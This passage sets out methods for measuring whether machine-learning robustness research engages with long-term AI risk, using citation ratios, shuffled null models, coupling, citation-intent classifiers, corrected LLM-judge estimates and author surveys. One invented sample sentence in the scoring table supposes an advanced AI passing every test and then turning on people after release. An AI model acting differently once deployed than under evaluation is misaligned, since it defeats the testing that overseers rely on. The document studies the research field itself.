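The expected number should take account of when the cited papers came out. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) reports that the average age of cited work in AI fell by 46 percent between 2013 and 2022. An AI researcher writing in 2022 would therefore be less likely to cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) than an earlier researcher would have been to cite a work of the same age, whatever the 2022 researcher thought of the book. The team can adjust for this by calculating the expected number separately for each publication year and adding the results. If 10,000 of the references are to papers from 2015, when risk papers were 0.2 percent of the literature,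 the expected number for that year is 20. If the other 30,000 are to papers from 2020, when the share was 0.6 percent, the expected number is 180. The total is still 200, but it would be lower if the references were mostly to older papers.

Matching by field is harder. Machine-learning researchers rarely cite philosophy, so a baseline that includes philosophy journals would make their lack of interest in philosophy look like a lack of interest in risk. But if the field is as narrow as "papers on AI risk", every comparable paper is a risk paper and the ratio is 1 by definition. A field such as "papers about AI, technical or not" is probably a sensible compromise.

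Another choice is whether to measure the risk corpus by its number of papers or by the citations it receives. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, applied this kind of ratio to 106,622 conference papers. They describe a baseline that preserves how many citations each subfield makes and receives, but the formula they print uses only the numbers of papers. Suppose that in the invented example, risk papers are 0.5 percent of the literature but receive only 0.2 percent of its citations. Measuring by citations instead of papers then lowers the expected number from 200 to 80 and raises the ratio from 0.3 to 0.75. Together, the two ratios show that distribution-shift papers seldom cite risk papers, mostly because risk papers receive few citations overall. When measuring by citations, the team should leave out those that risk papers make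 to one another. Otherwise, frequent citations within the risk literature would inflate the expected number and make the ratio misleadingly low.

### Shuffling the citations

A null model can handle these adjustments together. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) describes one for physics papers. A program picks two citations at random and swaps the papers they point to, unless the swap would create a duplicate citation or make a paper cite something from a later year. For example, the X-ray paper cites a 2016 paper on image segmentation, and a paper on game-playing agents cites *Concrete Problems*, also from 2016. After the swap, the X-ray paper cites *Concrete Problems* and the game paper cites the segmentation paper. Every paper still makes and receives as many citations as before.

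The physics study made 50 swaps for every citation in the network. Here, the team would allow a swap only if the two cited papers came from the same year and broad field. It would shuffle the network this way perhaps 1,000 times, each time counting the citations from distribution-shift papers to risk papers. If the shuffled counts were nearly always between 70 and 90, a real count of 60 would be unusually low.

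The network also has to include other AI papers. If the program shuffled only the 40,000 references made by distribution-shift papers, 60 of those references would still point to risk papers, no matter how many swaps it made.

Even a well-matched ratio of 0.3 might be ordinary. In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) calculated ratios between three branches of AI, using a simple baseline in which every paper is equally likely to be cited. These are some of their results for actual citations from 2022 to 2024.

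| Citations from | To | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Machine learning | 2.26 |
| Computer vision | Machine learning | 1.12 |
| Machine learning | Computer vision | 0.65 |
| Machine learning | Language processing | 0.38 |
| Computer vision | Language processing | 0.11 |

Specialists mostly cite others in their own area, so a low ratio doesn't show that one field rejects another, as the last row illustrates for vision and language research. The ratio for distribution shift therefore needs a comparison group. The team could take 1,000 machine-learning papers on unrelated subjects, such as faster training, from the same years and conferences. If those papers made 20 citations to the risk corpus, the distribution-shift papers would be three times as closely linked to it as ordinary machine-learning papers, even with a ratio far below 1.

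In the table, vision papers cite machine learning more than expected by chance, but machine-learning papers cite vision less. The team should therefore calculate a separate ratio for citations from risk papers to robustness papers. Suppose the risk papers make 20,000 references, 300 of them to a distribution-shift corpus that forms 1 percent of the literature. The number expected by chance is 200, so the ratio is 1.5. Together with the 0.3 in the other direction, this would suggest that people who write about catastrophe draw on robustness research, but robustness researchers take little notice of their work.

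The 60 citations might come from 60 papers with one citation each or from three surveys with 20 each, so the team should report the number of citing papers too. If 45 of the 60 citations were to *Concrete Problems*, leaving that paper out would reduce the ratio to about 0.08. The team should also repeat the count without citations between papers that share an author.

### Shared references and joint citations

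Two papers can be related even if neither cites the other. Bibliographic coupling links papers that cite the same earlier work. For example, the X-ray paper and a paper on whether advanced AI agents will behave differently after release might both cite the "WILDS" collection of distribution shifts. Co-citation links works that appear together in a later paper's references, as the X-ray paper and *Superintelligence* might.

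*Complex Systems Science* (2012) measures the strength of coupling between papers *i* and *j* as

ω = (references in common) / √(references in *i* × references in *j*)

If the X-ray paper has 40 references, the paper on agents has 90, and they share six, ω = 6 / √3,600 = 0.10. The value is 0 if two papers share no references and 1 if their lists are identical. Coupling depends only on the reference lists, so it works for papers too new to have been cited and doesn't change after publication. Co-citation can grow for decades, as *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) points out.

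*Multiplex coupling* (2026) describes the common practice of using co-citation to identify a field's intellectual base, the older works that its researchers build on, and coupling to identify its research fronts, the groups of current papers that use similar sources. Coupling could show that robustness and risk researchers were working from the same technical results without citing each other. Co-citation could show that someone regarded the two bodies of work as related, but if nearly all the joint citations were in surveys by people worried about catastrophe, robustness researchers might still be unaware of the connection.

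Neither method works well on single pairs of papers. *Generating Local Maps of Science using Deep Bibliographic Coupling* (2021) notes that two papers chosen at random almost never share a reference, and that sharing two or three out of 20 doesn't mean much. The value of 0.10 in the example is therefore weak evidence. It would be weaker if the six shared references were to standard tools, such as a widely cited optimisation algorithm. The team could drop the most-cited works and compare the links between whole corpora with those in a shuffled network. *Knowledge Evolution in Physics Research* (2017) did this kind of shuffling for coupling and found more strongly coupled pairs in the real network than in the shuffled ones.

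Direct citation should remain the main measure because, unlike coupling and co-citation, it shows that an author at least knew of the other work. *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy* (Klavans, 2015) found that direct citation also sorted papers into topics more accurately than the other two, though sorting papers is a different task from tracing influence.

### What are the citations for?

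Some citations are perfunctory, so the team should also find out why authors cited each paper. Software can help by classifying the sentence around each citation. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open language models on two standard datasets. SciCite has about 11,000 citations in three classes: background, method and comparison of results. ACL-ARC has about 2,000 citations in six classes, including "motivation" and "extends".

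They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100.

| Classifier | SciCite | ACL-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Best model given only instructions and examples | 80.4 | 61.7 |
| The same model after further training on the task | 86.8 | 68.5 |
| Best result Koloveas and colleagues found in earlier work | 89.5 | 76.5 |

The models had at most 27 billion parameters, and newer ones may well do better. But all the scores are much lower on ACL-ARC, which is the more relevant test because the team would want to separate motivation from background. Neither dataset has a class for concern about catastrophe. The "motivation" class would include a sentence that cited *Concrete Problems* to explain why hospitals need reliable models.

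Disagreement is also hard to detect. Muntakim and colleagues labelled relations between papers, such as one paper addressing another's limitations, and human annotators confirmed 79.9 percent of the labels they checked. They confirmed only 63 percent of the "dispute" labels, because phrases like "in contrast to" usually introduce a difference in method. A classifier could therefore mistake "unlike Amodei and colleagues, we use medical images" for disagreement with Amodei and colleagues' views about risk.

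Two people could read all 60 citations in the example in a few days, so the team doesn't need a classifier. Software becomes useful for larger sets, such as the roughly 5,000 papers that cite *Concrete Problems*.

Two simpler clues don't require judging intent. One is how often the paper mentions the cited work. The other is whether it also cites related work, a measure adapted from Fang and Evans (2025), *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*. Fang and Evans found that authors mention a paper 1.31 times on average when they cite none of its references and no other paper that cites it, compared with 1.82 times when they cite more of its references than of the papers that cite it. In the first case, authors also tend to use the paper as a component instead of discussing it. If a distribution-shift paper mentions *Concrete Problems* once and cites no other work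 on risk, its authors probably weren't taking part in a debate about catastrophe.

### A scale for long-term risk

Authors can discuss catastrophe without citing anyone, so the team also has to read the papers. It could adapt the four-point engagement scale that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used for safety and ethics. The sample sentences here are invented.

| Score | Treatment of long-term risk | Sample sentence |
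|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | "Models trained at one hospital often lose accuracy at another." |
| 2 | A passing mention or citation | "Similar failures in more capable systems could be catastrophic." |
| 3 | Discussion of a particular claim | "Some researchers argue that an advanced AI system could pass every test and still turn on people after release, but our results suggest that this assumes too little of the tests." |
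| 4 | The central topic | "We study whether detecting distribution shift could warn people before they lose control of an AI system." |

A 3 on the original scale requires a major theme. That is too strict for technical papers, which may spend eight of their nine pages on a method and its results. Here, a full paragraph that states a claim about catastrophe and responds to it should be enough for a 3.

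The score measures engagement, not agreement, so a paragraph dismissing fears of extinction would also get a 3. Coders should separately record the author's attitude and whether the passage appears in a required impact statement. They also need the full text, including appendices, and some practice on misleading examples, such as a paper on "catastrophic forgetting" that scores 1 because it doesn't otherwise discuss catastrophe.

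### Correcting a judge's mistakes

With thousands of papers, the team would probably have a language model do the first reading. Suppose the model flags 5 percent of distribution-shift papers as mentioning long-term risk, which means a score of 2 or more. The true share could be quite different, because the model makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of papers with a mention that it flags, and its specificity is the share of papers without a mention that it correctly leaves alone. If θ is the true share, the share it flags is

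*p* = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ, which gives an estimate that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the estimate is

(0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77 ≈ 2.6 percent

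In a group of 1,000 papers, about 26 mention long-term risk, and the model flags 21 of them. It also wrongly flags about 29 of the other 974. More than half of the 50 flags are false, even though the model correctly classifies 97 percent of the papers that don't mention long-term risk.

The estimate of the true share depends heavily on specificity. It would be 3.8 percent if specificity were 0.98 and zero if it were 0.95. The team therefore needs to measure specificity precisely, on papers that people have already coded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the same correction to a model that judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model made three mistakes on 94 dissimilar pairs, for a specificity of 0.968. With so small a sample, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 9 percent, a range too wide for measuring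 a share of 2.6 percent. Even if the team tested its model on 1,000 hand-coded papers that don't mention risk and found 30 mistakes, the estimate would range from about 1.2 to 4.0 percent, without counting any other source of error.

Low sensitivity causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model that missed most of the faults it was meant to find in automated customer transactions, and concluded that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate. If a judge caught one in five mentions of long-term risk and had no false positives, a flag rate of 1 percent would mean that 5 percent of papers had a mention. If sensitivity and specificity add up to only a little more than 1, the correction divides by a number close to zero and becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. For example, with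 a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.80, a change of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by ten points.

Measuring sensitivity takes a lot of reading because mentions are rare. If 2.6 percent of papers contain one, people would have to read about 3,800 random papers to find 100 that do. Using well-known papers on AI risk instead would make the model look more sensitive than it is, because those papers are easier to recognise than a single sentence in a medical paper. The correction also assumes that the model is equally accurate on every paper it judges, which is a good reason to test it separately on each corpus.

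For a study of this size, it would be better to have people read all 50 flagged papers, to remove the false positives, and then a sample of the 950 unflagged ones. About five of the 950 would contain a mention, and a random sample of 200 would find only about one of them. The team should therefore read extra papers that contain words such as "extinction" or "superintelligence" and adjust the estimate for this oversampling. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the correction and a method for dividing the hand-coding between positive and negative cases, which would help if the corpus were too large for this approach.

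### What if nobody mentions it?

Even if a random sample of 300 papers contained no mention of long-term risk, the true rate could still be near 1 percent. If it were exactly 1 percent, the chance of finding nothing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. In general, finding zero cases in *n* papers rules out rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. If there are 20,000 papers on distribution shift, a rate just under 1 percent would mean nearly 200 papers, more than enough to make up a small research community. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would require about 3,000 papers with no mentions.

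Comparing two corpora can require reading many papers. If 1 percent of distribution-shift papers and 3 percent of reward-misspecification papers mention long-term risk, the team needs about 770 papers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. There may not be that many reward-misspecification papers, in which case the team should read all of them.

### Asking the authors

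A survey is the most direct way to find researchers who worry about catastrophe but never write about it in their technical papers. The team could ask the researchers who wrote a random sample of papers why they chose the problem, first as an open question and then with a list that includes patients, customers, scientific curiosity, career reasons and long-term risk. It could also ask whether they would have written the same paper if they had been sure that AI could never threaten humanity. Riedel and Deibel applied a test close to this from the outside, but the researchers themselves are in a much better position to answer it. The answers should be anonymous, since some people left their concern about catastrophe out of their papers to avoid embarrassment.

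The main danger is that worried researchers will be more likely to reply. Suppose 50 of 1,000 authors had catastrophe in mind. If 60 percent of them respond but only 20 percent of the others do, there will be 30 replies from worried authors and 190 from the rest. Worried authors would then make up 14 percent of respondents but only 5 percent of all the authors surveyed. A neutral survey title, such as "How researchers choose problems", would help, as would phoning some of the people who didn't reply. Memory is another problem, because someone who became worried in 2023 may remember having been worried in 2019.

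A check of publication histories avoids both problems. The team would look for each author's earlier papers on catastrophic risk and for grants from funders concerned about it. This check can also be misleading, since a student may have joined one paper on AI risk as a favour to a supervisor, and it would miss anyone who never published on the subject. If the survey and the publication histories identified many of the same people, the team could trust both a little more.

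### Where to get the reference lists

OpenAlex is an obvious starting point because it is free and had 271.3 million records in November 2025. But Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, found that 64 percent of its records listed no references and 40 percent had no abstract. Some of these are editorials or library guides, and coverage of recent research articles is better. A more serious problem for this study is that OpenAlex drops references to documents it doesn't index, so references to forum posts on catastrophic risk would probably be missing. Web of Science and Scopus keep a record of references to documents they don't index.

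*Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) puts the gap at about six references per paper, among recent papers that all the databases cover. For a paper with 40 references, that is 15 percent. Losing a random 15 percent would hardly change the citation ratio, but reports and web pages are more likely to be missing than conference papers. Li and colleagues also mention that OpenAlex can count different versions of a paper separately. The team would have to merge each preprint with its published version, or some of the citations of *Concrete Problems* could be lost. To check publication histories, the team would also have to merge author profiles, because OpenAlex often splits one person's work between several.

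Semantic Scholar has gaps too. Muntakim and colleagues requested references from it for 32,559 papers from leading AI conferences and journals and received them for only 21,633, or 66 percent. At that rate, about 340 of the 1,000 distribution-shift papers would have no reference list. The team should treat those as missing data, not as papers that cite nothing on risk.

ETO's Map of Science draws on over 287 million publications, but the underlying data aren't public, and coverage of the most recent year or two is incomplete. The map now relies partly on wording, so two clusters could look connected just because both use the word "robust".

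None of these databases seems good enough by itself. The best approach is probably to use them to find papers, then extract the references from the full texts. This is practical because most machine-learning papers are available as preprints. The extraction should also include web links in footnotes, where authors often cite blog posts. Checking 100 papers by hand would show how many references to risk literature each source misses.

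### Which result would support which reading?

Before looking at the data, the team should write down what it expects under each explanation. "Matched papers" in this table are the machine-learning papers on unrelated subjects.

| Explanation | Robustness papers citing risk papers | Risk papers citing robustness papers | Scores of 3 or 4 | Authors who report the motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about catastrophe drives much robustness research | More than matched papers do | Could be high or low | Fairly common | Many |
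| The two literatures share only topics and vocabulary | About as often as matched papers do | Below chance | Rare | Few |
| Risk researchers borrow from robustness research | About as often as matched papers do | Above chance | Rare | Few |
| Robustness researchers cite risk papers out of habit | More than matched papers do | Could be high or low | Rare | Few |
| Robustness researchers are worried but don't write about it | About as often as matched papers do | Could be high or low | Rare | Many |

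In three of the five rows, robustness papers cite risk papers about as often as matched papers do, so the citation ratio can't separate these explanations by itself. The survey distinguishes unstated worry from a lack of interest. If the budget allowed only two measurements, a survey and a hand-coded random sample would probably be more informative than a very careful citation map.

The team also has to decide what "many" and "rare" mean, and its thresholds will be more credible if it sets them before the survey. For example, it could accept the first explanation only if at least 20 percent of authors report the motive, after adjusting for non-response, though someone else might prefer 10 percent. The answers could also differ between subjects. If reward misspecification fit the first row and distribution shift fit the third, an average over all robustness research would describe neither.
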